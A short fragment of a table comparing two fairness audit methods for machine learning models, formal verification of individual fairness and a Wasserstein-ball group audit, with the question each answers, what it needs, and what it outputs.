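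| Formal verification | Can any two similar inputs get outputs that are too far apart? | Parameters and a metric; queries are enough if the inputs are few | A proof or a counterexample, though the answer may be "undecided" |
| Group audit with a Wasserstein ball | How large could the gap between groups become if the population shifted? | Group membership, labels for some measures, and distances to the boundary | An upper bound on the gap with a chosen probability, if the sample and radius are large enough |
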